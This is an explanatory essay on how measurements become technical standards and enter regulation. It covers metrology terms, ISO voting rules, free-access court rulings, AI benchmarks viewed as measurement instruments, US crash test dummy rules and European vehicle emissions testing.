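# How AI measurements become technical standards and enter regulation

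## How a measurement becomes part of a law or an industry standard

Many laws and industry standards depend on measurements. A regulator may ban a car, a cigarette or a medical device because a test result fails to meet a numerical limit, and companies write similar limits into their contracts. Some legislatures, agencies and industry groups have recently begun to attach consequences to the scores of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers and outside testers score these systems on capabilities and safety, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems.

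A score becomes part of a law or an industry standard through committee procedure, administrative law and commercial pressure. Whether it deserves that role is a question for metrology, the science of measurement.

### What makes a number a measurement

A measurement instrument, in the broad sense, is a fixed procedure that turns an object or system into a number. A fuel pump, for example, runs fuel through a meter and displays 20.00 litres. The measurand is the quantity that the measurement is meant to determine, and it needs careful definition even for a fuel pump. Petrol expands by roughly 0.1 per cent per degree Celsius, so twenty litres at 25 °C contain about one per cent less fuel by mass than twenty litres at 15 °C. Someone who wants to know the energy in the tank therefore needs a different number from someone who wants to know the volume.

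The reference work for these terms is the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, or JCGM (2012). It defines the measurand as the quantity *intended* to be measured. A commentary, *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, says that analysts therefore have to think clearly about what they are going to measure and state it at the start of any publication of the result. If a measurement of fuel doesn't specify the temperature, for example, the amount remains uncertain however good the meter is. JCGM calls this definitional uncertainty and treats it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand.

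Suppose an inspector runs the pump to 20.00 litres five times, catches the fuel in a calibrated can, and measures 19.97, 19.95, 19.96, 19.94 and 19.98 litres. Repeatability is how close such results are to each other when the procedure, operator, equipment and place stay the same and little time passes. Reproducibility is how close they are when those conditions change, for instance when laboratories in other towns test the same meter with their own staff and cans. Reproducibility is harder to achieve, and it matters more for a law because the law has to work in every town.

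On average the pump delivers 0.04 litres less than it displays. This is a systematic error, meaning that it stays the same when the inspector repeats the check. The scatter around it is random error, which averages out over more repeats. Measurement uncertainty is the range within which the true value plausibly lies, given the result. To calculate it, the inspector combines all the known sources of error. The scatter of the five draws gives the average a standard uncertainty of about 0.0071 litres. If the can's calibration certificate adds 0.005 litres, and temperature is left aside, the combined uncertainty is about 0.0087 litres, because independent contributions combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Metrologists usually multiply this by a coverage factor of 2 to get a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The pump is therefore short by 40 millilitres,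 plus or minus 17. If the law set its threshold, the value at which a product fails, at 50 millilitres, that value would fall inside the range. The inspector could not tell from this result alone whether the pump was legal, and would need a decision rule, which is a stated way of turning an uncertain result into a pass or fail.

The can needs checking too, so a calibration laboratory compares it with a more accurate vessel. Traceability is an unbroken chain of such comparisons that links a result to an agreed reference. The laboratory's vessel has been compared with a still more accurate one, and the chain ends at a national metrology institute, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States or the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt in Germany. These institutes realise the units of measurement from their definitions, keep the national references,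 and compare them with one another's so that a litre is the same in Ohio and Bavaria. Each comparison adds some uncertainty, which the laboratory has to state.

Most inspectors rely on accredited laboratories rather than dealing directly with a national institute. Accreditation formally recognizes that a laboratory is competent to do a given test. The international standard usually used, ISO/IEC 17025, requires a laboratory to show that its staff are competent and impartial, its methods are valid for their purpose, its equipment is calibrated and its uncertainties are evaluated. The laboratory must also check its results, for example by testing the same items as other laboratories. Accreditation covers only named tests, so accreditation for testing fuel meters does not extend to blood samples. It also does not guarantee that the fuel pumps a laboratory tests are accurate.

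A measurement can meet all these conditions and still lack construct validity, a term from psychological testing for the degree to which a test measures the ability or property it is meant to measure. For example, a European Union directive caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that filter cigarettes may emit, and refers to international standards for the methods of measuring them. A Dutch foundation against youth smoking objected that the cigarettes on sale exceed those limits. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the Rotterdam District Court found the prescribed method inconsistent with the directive, holding that it took too little account of smokers covering part of the filter as they smoke. Laboratories using such a method could all get the same result for a cigarette and still be wrong about how much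 of these substances reaches a smoker's lungs.

### How committees write a standard

The word "standard" has two meanings here. A measurement standard is a reference such as the inspector's can. A documentary standard is a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. This is the usual international definition, which *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST, adopts. Many such documents contain a measurement procedure. From here on, "standard" means a documentary standard.

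The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, follows a published procedure. After someone proposes a new standard, the national bodies that take part in the relevant technical committee have three months to vote on whether it is needed internationally. The proposal needs a simple majority, and at least five members must promise support and name experts. A working group of experts then writes drafts until its members agree on a technical solution. The parent committee circulates the result as a committee draft, collects comments and votes, and repeats this until it reaches consensus. All of ISO's national members then have three months to comment and vote on the draft in a public enquiry, and they show it to interested parties at home. A final yes-or-no vote lasts two months, and ISO then publishes the text.

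To pass either of the last two votes, a draft needs the approval of two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Suppose thirty participating countries and thirty others vote. If twenty participants approve and ten object, the draft meets the first condition, but it still fails if six of the other countries vote no, because sixteen negative votes out of sixty is more than a quarter. A minority can therefore send a draft back, which is part of why the process is slow. Even the vocabulary of measurement must go through such a process. A new edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) went out for public enquiry in April 2026, with comments open until July.

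Working-group members formally act as independent experts, not national delegates. Their employers mostly pay for their time and travel, so companies with large standards departments are better represented than small firms, consumer groups or universities. In December 2026, three European associations of small businesses and builders called for stronger representation of small firms in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). The European Commission fills some of the gap with grants to the European standards organisations for drafting, secretariats and outside expertise, and one programme it describes has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European experts on information technology standards.

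Standards bodies are funded by membership fees, certification, training and document sales, in widely varying proportions. According to *The end of the “paywall” for standards*, an article from KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, the British, French and Spanish bodies now earn little from selling documents and much from certification and test marks. Germany's DIN avoids certification to remain a neutral moderator, which makes it more vulnerable if people stop paying for documents.

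### Five routes to legal or commercial force

ISO standards are voluntary in themselves. A measurement gains force when a law, a regulator or a customer attaches consequences to it, which commonly happens in five ways.

A legislature or agency can write the full measurement procedure into the rule, including the apparatus, the steps, the arithmetic and the limit. Everyone can then read it for free, officials are accountable for all of it, and no private committee can change it. Revision is slow, however. To change a temperature or a tolerance in a regulation, a US agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them, which often takes years. The agency also needs its own engineers who understand the test well enough to draft it.

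Incorporation by reference makes an outside document binding by citing it in a law or regulation. Drafting is quick because the document already exists, and the government can draw on expertise it may not have. Public control is weaker because the people who wrote the document answer to a standards body. How easily the rule can change depends on how the citation is worded. US federal regulations cite a fixed edition, and a later one has no legal effect until the agency amends its rule. The agency keeps control, but the law can become outdated. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the building-code case described below, the standards body had updated nine of the ten disputed standards since the 2018 code that cited them. Citing a standard "as amended from time to time" avoids this problem but lets a private committee change the law by vote, possibly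 without any legislator noticing.

The European Union uses a milder instrument for most products. The law states only essential requirements in general terms. The Commission then asks one of the three recognised European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) for a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written to support that law. Once the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, whoever follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that their product is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this moves the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the product does not comply. Manufacturers may still prove compliance another way, but the expense will deter most of them.

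Public authorities control the request for a standard and the review of it, while the standards bodies do the drafting. The process is slow. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports an average of six years per standard, which the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut to four. The proposal would also set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission may use "common specifications" because a full standard is not ready. A revised standard has to go through the process again, since a new edition carries no presumption of conformity until it is cited in the Official Journal. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, relies on this process for high-risk systems.

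A government can also reward the use of a measurement without requiring it. Under a safe harbour, a firm that follows a named method or framework is protected from a penalty or a lawsuit. Ohio gives businesses with a recognised kind of cybersecurity programme a defence against some claims after a data breach. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration keeps a list of standards it recognises, and a maker of medical devices can declare conformity to one of them in place of some of the evidence it would otherwise submit. An agency can add or remove standards on a list much faster than it can amend a regulation, but the public has less say in what the list includes, and a poor test on it protects firms whose products are unsafe.

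Customers can make a measurement a requirement without legislation. A large buyer can refuse products that lack a certain test result, an insurer can charge more for them, and a government can put the test in its purchasing contracts. Insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, in the 1890s because faulty electrical equipment was burning down buildings they had insured. This route is the fastest and the easiest to revise, since the next contract can name a different test. But buyers choose the measurement for their own reasons. People who bear the risk but aren't party to the purchase have no say in the choice, and suppliers face pressure only on the issues customers care about.

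### The American preference for private standards

In the United States, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, most of which are private organisations, in carrying out their policies. An agency may decline to use such a standard if doing so would be inconsistent with law or otherwise impractical, but it must explain its reasons to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and rules. OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, gives more detailed guidance. It describes a consensus body by its procedures: openness, a balance of interests, due process, a right of appeal, and consensus, which need not mean unanimity. It also encourages agencies to send staff to the committees.

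The policy saves the government the cost of writing its own standards and spares manufacturers from having to meet a separate set for federal purposes. But it depends on a suitable private standard already existing. If no committee has agreed on how to measure something an agency wants to regulate, the agency has to wait, help write a standard, or justify writing its own. Agencies that want to regulate AI are in roughly that position. Lane cites NIST's finding that relatively few projects of the main international AI standards committee have been about measurement. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, would leave AI standards to flexible processes with many participants, but still says an effective standard must include performance requirements and transparent validation methods.

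### Whether people may read the law for free

Private standards are usually copyrighted and often expensive. When a law cites one, a citizen may have to pay a private organisation to find out what the law requires. Carl Malamud, an American activist, has contested this for years in American and European courts through the non-profit Public.Resource.Org.

In Europe, the organisation and an Irish partner, Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, and the Commission refused. On 5 March 2024 the EU Court of Justice annulled the refusal. According to Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money*, the Court reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so people must have free access to them. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC read the ruling more narrowly. In *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), issued the same day, they accepted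 an overriding public interest in disclosure but maintained that copyright survives. The applicants' law firms claimed in a press release, reported by Euronews (2024), that the outcome would require "a full reset" of European standardisation.

In April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union took the matter further in the cigarette case, which concerned a measurement method. It held that the Dutch foundation must be able to check cigarettes against the limits using the ISO methods the directive refers to, and that access to those methods must be general, effective, free of charge and non-discriminatory. The EU has to bear the cost. But all the parties had been able to read the official text, so whatever the Rotterdam court thought of the prescribed method, the foundation could not rely on another one to have the cigarettes withdrawn, as it wanted to. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed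 this judgment too, again on the ground that it leaves copyright untouched.

American courts have reached a similar result through fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit held that Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit, could post standards that government had incorporated into law. ASTM, a standards body that began with materials testing, then sued UpCodes, a company that posts building codes free of charge and sells premium subscriptions. The International Building Code cited the disputed standards, and Philadelphia and other places adopted that code into law, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's page *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc* (2026). In April 2026 the Third Circuit refused to grant a preliminary injunction against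 UpCodes. Because the case was at that early stage, the ruling establishes only that UpCodes is likely to win on fair use, as the U.S. Copyright Office notes.

Standards bodies argue that copyright funds their work and protects their independence. Drafting, meetings and secretariats are expensive, and sales make the firms that use the documents pay for them. Without that income, they argue, taxpayers or sponsors would have to pay and might expect influence in return. A commentary on Mass Law Blog argues that the D.C. Circuit underestimated the economic consequences, and that this concern has been confirmed now that a commercial company has the same defence. ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, have sued the Commission. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025) notice, they argue, among other things, that the Commission never assessed whether the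 public interest in disclosure extends to international standards as distinct from harmonised ones. The cigarette ruling, which dealt with ISO's own texts, probably makes that distinction harder to defend.

So far there is little sign of the feared losses. Marion Winkenbach, who runs DIN's publishing arm and would have every reason to report losses, told KAN that no negative financial effect had yet appeared. Only 3,614 of the 24,982 European standards of CEN and CENELEC, about one in seven, are harmonised. Winkenbach also attributes the lack of losses partly to the national institutes' narrow reading of the 2024 ruling. DIN, for example, lets people view a standard on screen but charges them to download or print it. If courts require more access, losses may still appear. Slovenia has already moved to tax funding. At a hearing of the EU's advisory Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026),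 Guillaume Roty, the Commission's head of standards policy, listed implementing the Court's rulings among the aims of the current reform.

### Why a test of an AI model is a measurement instrument

A benchmark for AI models is a fixed procedure for scoring a model, made up of a test set, instructions, settings and a scoring method. Like a fuel pump, it can be checked for repeatability, reproducibility and uncertainty. Repeatability may suffer because the same model can answer the same question differently on a second run. Reproducibility may suffer because another laboratory can get a different score if it words the instructions differently, gives the model other tools or puts more effort into elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance the model is capable of. Scores also carry uncertainty. A model that answers 320 of 400 questions correctly scores 80 per cent, but if the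 questions are a random sample of a larger field, sampling alone gives that score a margin of error of about four percentage points either side.

A count of correct answers is a quantity, but the ability inferred from it may not be one in the way that length or volume is. Measurement practice has long included such cases. JCGM mentions Rockwell C hardness, a number engineers obtain by pressing a diamond cone into steel under a set load. It is outside the system of physical quantities because only empirical relations connect it to the others. The procedure defines the number, yet buyers still specify steel by it. The draft of the vocabulary's next edition, from JCGM (2023), also has a chapter on properties that can be classified but not quantified, which makes room for tests that sort answers into classes such as "refused" and "complied".

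Hardness testing has traceability, which AI testing largely lacks. Laboratories check their machines against steel blocks of known hardness, whose values are traceable to national institutes. A model that its developer had frozen, and whose score several laboratories had agreed on, could in principle serve as a similar reference for AI tests. Secrecy is a harder problem. A developer who has a benchmark's questions can train a model on them, and the score then no longer measures what it did. Hardness testing avoids this problem because a steel bar stays the same when its maker reads the Rockwell procedure. If a European directive based a limit on an AI benchmark, the principle of the cigarette judgment would favour letting the people the directive protects read the method, but the test's validity could depend on keeping at least the questions from the companies being tested.

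## Crash test dummies in United States vehicle safety rules

A crash test dummy is a measurement instrument shaped like a person. Engineers belt it into a car, crash the car into a barrier, and record how hard the head decelerates, how far the chest compresses and what forces pass through the neck and legs. In the United States, these readings help determine whether a manufacturer may sell the car. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208 sets limits for the readings, and Part 572 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations describes the dummies.

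The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes both, but it does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA tests some of them afterwards. A company that certifies a car from its own crash tests therefore needs to know that the government's dummy will give about the same result. In the early 1970s, car companies had good reason to doubt this.

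### The ruling against the first dummy

Standard 208 began in 1967 as a rule about fitting seat belts, but few Americans wore them. Around 1970, about 20 to 30 per cent used a lap belt, and at most 5 per cent used a lap belt with a shoulder harness. NHTSA decided to require "passive" restraints, which work without action by the occupant. In practice this meant airbags. To show that a restraint worked, a manufacturer would crash the car with dummies inside and compare the dummies' readings with injury limits. The dummies had to follow J963, a recommended practice of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE).

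Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and a group of importers challenged the rule in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the court accepted most of it. The judges held that NHTSA could demand safety technology that manufacturers had not yet developed, and that it had enough evidence to prefer passive restraints. But the Safety Act of 1966 says that a standard must "be stated in objective terms". The majority took this to mean that a test must give identical results when repeated under exactly the same conditions, demonstrate compliance decisively through a rational procedure, and rely on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion.

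J963 did not ensure that conforming dummies gave consistent results. It allowed the neck to be anything from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. Two dummies could both conform to it and still record widely different peak chest decelerations. The head's construction was loose enough to affect the accelerometer inside it. SAE's own dummy subcommittee had said in 1971 that J963 described a research tool in general terms and could serve only as a guide.

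NHTSA had never claimed otherwise, and called the J963 dummy the best available. It promised better specifications later, and promised not to penalise a manufacturer whose own properly conducted tests showed a pass if NHTSA concluded that differences between dummies explained the agency's failing result. The judges rejected both answers. They reasoned that a company could not be expected to develop a restraint without a reliable device to test it on, and that the second promise replaced a measurement with an investigation in which the agency might make up to three subjective judgements. They struck out the paragraph that specified the dummy and told NHTSA to delay the passive-restraint requirement until a reasonable time after it had issued a better specification.

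Judge William Miller dissented in part. In his view, "objective" meant only that a standard had to be measurable, and the Act treated the standard separately from the method of testing compliance. On that reading, NHTSA could have set the injury limits first and had the industry help develop the dummy. Miller warned that the majority was indefinitely postponing a device that promised to save lives. His warning about delay was fair, since the 1972 rule "foundered both in the courts and in Congress", according to the later appeals court ruling in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*.

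Read literally, the majority's definition is also too strict, since no instrument gives identical results every time. The court was more practical in its instructions to NHTSA, asking for specifications that would produce comparable results among testing agencies, which a metrologist would call reproducibility. The manufacturers had also argued that the dummy poorly predicted what happens to a human body. This is a complaint about construct validity, and the judges expressly declined to decide it. The ruling therefore required NHTSA to make the dummy consistent but not to show that it was a good stand-in for a person.

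### A dummy defined by drawings

Federal standards specify how a car must perform and leave the design to manufacturers. But NHTSA pointed out in 1971 that a dummy is a test instrument, not regulated equipment, so a regulation could fix its design with detailed drawings. The agency did this in 1973 with Part 572, which initially described Hybrid II, a dummy of an average-sized man.

The contents list of *Anthropomorphic Test Devices* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers a dummy part by part, from the head, neck and thorax to the lumbar spine, abdomen and pelvis, and then the limbs, followed by the test conditions and instruments. The regulation makes the dummy's drawings binding by incorporating them by reference. For one side-impact dummy, it lists separate drawings for assemblies as small as the left arm.

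Two dummies built from the same drawings can behave differently, because rubber ages and foam varies from batch to batch. Part 572 therefore adds performance tests for the main parts. A laboratory drops the head from a set height onto a steel plate and checks that the peak acceleration falls within a permitted range. It swings the neck on a pendulum, stops the pendulum sharply and measures how far the head rotates. It also strikes the chest with a weighted impactor. If a part's reading is out of range, the laboratory must repair or replace the part before using the dummy in a crash test.

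In July 1986 NHTSA added a second average-sized male dummy, the Hybrid III, which General Motors had developed with more sensors and a more humanlike neck and chest. At first manufacturers could use either the Hybrid III or the older Hybrid II. During the 1990s NHTSA withdrew the Hybrid II and made the Hybrid III compulsory. The overlap spared companies from retesting every existing design at once, but it also allowed two cars to meet the same standard in tests with different dummies.

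Even small corrections are slow because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Hybrid III Test Dummy* (1986) cites a fixed version of the drawings. In 2014 an association of car manufacturers petitioned NHTSA about a smaller dummy in the same family. In January 2025 NHTSA issued the final rule revising that dummy's chest jacket and spine box. NHTSA (2025) then postponed the rule's effective date until 20 March because of a new administration's freeze on regulations.

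### From a reading to a pass mark

A dummy records forces but does not get hurt, so setting the limits in Standard 208 requires evidence of which readings correspond to which injuries in people. Most of this evidence comes from tests on donated bodies. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), a report to Congress, describes the current method, which uses matched pairs. Researchers put a body through a sled test or strike it with an impactor, then examine it for injuries. They put a dummy through the same test and note its readings. After enough pairs, they can draw a curve that gives the probability of, say, a broken rib at each level of chest compression in the dummy. Volunteers supply data on how living people move in impacts too mild to injure them. For the neck, NHTSA repeated sled tests that the Naval Biodynamics Laboratory had run with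 male volunteers.

Someone still has to choose a point on the curve as the limit. People differ in how much they can withstand, so whoever sets the limit accepts some risk of injury below it.

The best-known limit in Standard 208 applies to the head injury criterion, or HIC. It combines how hard the head decelerates with how long the deceleration lasts:

HIC = the maximum, over all intervals from t1 to t2, of (t2 − t1) × (mean acceleration from t1 to t2)^2.5

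Time is in seconds and acceleration in g, multiples of the acceleration due to gravity. A computer searches the recording for the interval of up to 15 milliseconds that gives the highest value, which must not exceed 700.

Suppose the head decelerates at a constant 60 g for 15 milliseconds. Every interval has the same mean deceleration, so the longest one gives the highest score, which is 0.015 × 60^2.5, or about 418, and the car passes. At 80 g for the same time, the score is about 859 and the car fails. The score roughly doubles when deceleration rises by a third. A car would reach the limit at about 74 g for a constant 15-millisecond pulse and at about 114 g for a 5-millisecond one.

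This trade-off between intensity and duration comes from research that began at Wayne State University in Detroit. Researchers there dropped cadaver heads onto hard surfaces to find out what fractured the skull in a few milliseconds. For longer durations, they drew on experiments with animals and with volunteers who rode rocket sleds. The acceleration a head could tolerate fell as the duration grew, and the exponent of 2.5 approximates the slope of that relationship. In March 1972, NHTSA proposed a new way to calculate its head injury limit, and it adopted the change later that year, while the *Chrysler* case was pending.

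Like Rockwell hardness, the HIC is defined by the procedure used to measure it. It is useful to the extent that it predicts injury. Its main weakness as a predictor is that it includes only straight-line acceleration, although rotation of the head can also injure the brain.

### The slow arrival of THOR

The Hybrid III dates from the 1970s. Its intended successor is the Test Device for Human Occupant Restraint, or THOR, which has more sensors and a more humanlike response. It comes in an average male version, the THOR-50M, and a small female version, the THOR-05F. The numbers are percentiles of body size, so the THOR-05F is smaller than about 95 per cent of women.

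The male version came first. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; THOR 50th Percentile Adult Male Test Dummy* (2023) proposed adding it to Part 572. NHTSA planned a separate proposal to let manufacturers use it instead of the Hybrid III under Standard 208. The Hybrid III had also entered the standard as an option. According to *US Spring 2024 Regulatory Agenda Confirms THOR-50M Final Rule* (2024), by the dummy maker Humanetics, the government then expected to issue a final Part 572 rule in November 2024. NHTSA was still considering comments on the Part 572 proposal when it reported to Congress in 2026.

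Work on the female version has taken more than a decade. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) dates the first three prototypes to 2015–2018 and the first full evaluation to 2018–2022. The early design withstood six full-vehicle crashes in the front seat, but in rear-seat sled tests at 56 km/h, parts and sensors in its chest broke and data was lost. Engineers redesigned the chest, and the new version was undamaged in the same test.

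NHTSA then tested whether different copies of the dummy gave consistent results, the question the *Chrysler* judges had asked about J963. It ran three dummies in its own laboratory and sent another to three outside laboratories, using fifteen kinds of test. NHTSA reports no concerns about repeatability or reproducibility in data from more than 570 tests. This is strong evidence that the dummy is consistent under standard qualification conditions, but crash tests across a range of current cars are still to come.

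In November 2025 NHTSA released the drawings, assembly manual and qualification procedures for the THOR-05F. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* quotes the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, as admitting, "This took far longer than anyone would like." The headline was premature, because the Department of Transportation had said only that it would consider the dummy for ratings and compliance tests once a final rule was out. NBC expected it to enter safety testing no earlier than 2027 or 2028. The injury criteria and the seating procedure were also unfinished when NHTSA reported to Congress. Laboratories can take readings from a THOR-05F without them, but regulators need both before they can fail a car based on those readings.

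### Ratings that can move before the law

Crash tests also affect manufacturers through consumer ratings. NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program, which began in 1978, gives cars one to five stars for frontal crashes, side crashes and rollovers. Participation is voluntary, but virtually all major manufacturers take part, according to *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley. The stars appear on a sticker in the car's window, where shoppers can easily see a poor rating, so most companies try to earn a good one.

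A rating programme can adopt a new instrument sooner than a legal standard can, because a bad result reduces a company's sales but does not take the car off the market. Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme, has used the THOR-50M in frontal tests since 2020, while the American proposal to add the same dummy to Part 572 dates from 2023 and is still pending.

The American programme has less of this freedom, since NHTSA, the agency that runs it, also writes the law. The programme's December 2024 roadmap would have brought the THOR-50M into frontal ratings from model year 2027, according to Humanetics' *NCAP Final Rule Roadmap Summary*. In September 2025 NHTSA (2025) delayed the planned updates by a year. In August 2026 it proposed a new roadmap that would delay the updated crashworthiness ratings by two years, according to *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), a summary by the policy-tracking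 service PRIA. Yet the agency's 2026 report to Congress describes a strategy to meet, and possibly beat, the earlier roadmap's dates for the female dummies.

Ratings programmes can also drop a test more easily. In the same August notice, NHTSA proposed ending a test of side airbags on occupants sitting out of position. It said that the results are hard to reproduce and that nobody has shown they correlate with real injuries.

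### Whom the average man leaves out

The most persistent criticism of the American rules is that they best protect people who resemble an average man. That criticism needs some qualification, because NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Dummy; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) added a small female Hybrid III to Part 572, and Standard 208 uses it in frontal crash and airbag tests. But designers produced the early small female dummies largely by scaling down a midsize man, even though a woman's pelvis, ribcage and neck differ from a man's in shape as well as size.

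NHTSA has published evidence that supports the critics. Its study found that in frontal crashes, women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were 46 per cent higher than men's, and their odds of such an injury to the foot or ankle were 128 per cent higher. Height was not significantly associated with injury risk for 86 per cent of the injuries studied, which suggests that a dummy that is merely shorter will miss much of the difference between the sexes. However, women's risk was significantly higher in only 26 per cent of the study's 150 statistical models, and the difference was not significant for most serious injuries, including those to the head and chest. A percentage increase in odds also overstates the increase in risk when an injury is common.

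NHTSA replies that newer cars have closed most of the gap in deaths between women and men. In vehicles from model years 1960 to 2009, women in front seats were 18.3 per cent more likely to die than men in physically similar crashes. The figure fell to 6.3 per cent for model years 2010 to 2020, and to 2.9 per cent for 2015 to 2020 alone. NHTSA links the improvement to better airbags and seat belts, which manufacturers developed while the older dummies were in use. This is evidence that protection for women can improve without a new dummy, but death rates provide little evidence about non-fatal injuries such as broken ankles.

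*Fischer Reintroduces She DRIVES Act to Improve Passenger Vehicle Safety*, from Senator Deb Fischer's office, cites NHTSA data for a much starker claim, that 1,300 fewer women would die each year if their death and injury rates were comparable to men's. If the gap in new cars is as small as NHTSA estimates, that number should fall as older cars leave the road.

Senator Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, wants Congress to speed up the process. She told the Associated Press, in a report that EMS1 carried, that dummies should "reflect an average woman as well as a man". The bill would not quite achieve that, because it calls for the small female dummy. No American standard uses a dummy of average female size.

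Some evidence suggests that an average-sized female dummy would be worth having. *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests with car seats* (Svensson, 2026) compared average-sized male and female dummies in rear impacts at 16 km/h. The two seats tested, from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4, had protected men's and women's necks differently in real crashes. The dummies also responded noticeably differently, and Svensson concludes that results from one sex cannot substitute for results from the other. Two seats are a small sample, but they were a sensible choice because injury records already existed to compare with the tests.

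NHTSA has not committed to an average-sized female dummy. It is collecting data to help it decide whether one is needed, and meanwhile supports a computer model of an average woman's body, which researchers can use to simulate many more crashes than a laboratory could stage. Vogel (2026), a law review article critical of Fischer's bill, recommends requiring the THOR-05F in the ratings programme while research on the average-sized dummy continues. The bill sets fixed deadlines, the first only 15 days after enactment. According to LegisLetter's *S. 161* (2026), the bill had been on the Senate calendar since July 2025 and had not passed by June 2026.

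## Vehicle emissions tests in Europe and the diesel scandal

American manufacturers certify the safety of their own cars but need a government certificate for exhaust emissions. In the European Union, a national authority has to approve each type of car before it goes on sale, and approval in one member state is valid in all the others. To get approval, the manufacturer must show that the exhaust stays within legal limits for several pollutants, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. A laboratory test also produces the car's official figures for fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2), and many governments base car taxes on the CO2 figure.

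Until 2017, the laboratory test was the New European Driving Cycle, or NEDC. Its speeds were public and the same for every ordinary car, so engineers knew years in advance exactly what a new model would have to do.

### The old laboratory cycle

In an NEDC test, the car stood on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that turn under the wheels, while the driver followed a prescribed speed trace and instruments analysed the exhaust. The trace lasted 1,180 seconds, just under 20 minutes, and covered 10.93 km, with four rounds of a slow urban pattern and then one faster stretch. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), by Thompson, Carder and colleagues, reports that the car averaged 33 km/h and was stationary for about a quarter of the time. It reached 120 km/h but spent only 7 per cent of the test above 90 km/h. Acceleration was roughly half the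 level the same researchers recorded on Californian roads.

A technical service, a test organisation designated by the national authority, ran or witnessed the test, often in the manufacturer's own laboratory. The manufacturer chose and paid the technical service and supplied the road-load values, which set how much air and tyre resistance the test rollers simulated. Engineers determine these values by letting a car coast down from speed on a track.

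The rules included tolerances because no laboratory can match every setting exactly. The driver could stray slightly from the speed trace, the room temperature could vary within a range, and the manufacturer could declare a CO2 value slightly below the measured one. Each tolerance was reasonable by itself, but a manufacturer could use the favourable end of all of them at once.

### A growing gap on the road

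In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, began comparing cars' official CO2 figures with their emissions in ordinary driving. Fuel records are enough for this, because nearly all the carbon in fuel leaves the exhaust as CO2. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The data came from drivers who log each fill-up on websites such as Germany's Spritmonitor.de, from company fleets and their fuel cards, and from road tests by magazines and motoring clubs. New cars emitted about 8 per cent more CO2 than their official figures in 2001 and 39 per cent more in 2017, with nearly all the growth coming before 2016.

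People who log their fuel on Spritmonitor.de may not be typical drivers, but their results closely match those of a German household panel designed to be representative. A constant bias would also affect the size of the gap more than its growth. A Swiss motoring club tests only about 20 models a year, but the gap it measured grew by about 35 percentage points over two decades. The club says that its driver and driving style have not changed, so worse driving cannot explain the trend.

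A better explanation is that manufacturers had more to gain from a low official figure. In 2009 the EU set binding CO2 targets for manufacturers, with penalties for missing them, and official emissions then fell by about 3 per cent a year, compared with 1 per cent before. Much of that reduction appeared only in laboratory tests. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2024) reports that official emissions from combustion and hybrid cars fell by 19.5 per cent between 2009 and 2022, while their emissions on the road fell by 5.8 per cent.

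Tietge and colleagues attribute most of the growth in the gap to manufacturers optimising cars for the test and using loopholes in it. Independent organisations measured higher road-load resistance than the manufacturers had submitted. Road load accounts for more than a third of the gap in one study they cite, and laboratory tolerances and flexibilities account for more than half in another. The gap also jumped when manufacturers redesigned a model, which is when engineers have the best chance to prepare it for the test. New equipment contributed less. Air conditioning, for example, uses fuel on the road but stayed off in the laboratory.

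### Tolerances and defeat devices

Much of this was legal. An earlier edition, ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2014), says it does not intend to incriminate manufacturers, since the NEDC was not originally designed to measure average fuel consumption and had some features that could be exploited. A manufacturer that tests a car in a warm room reports a real result, but one obtained under favourable conditions.

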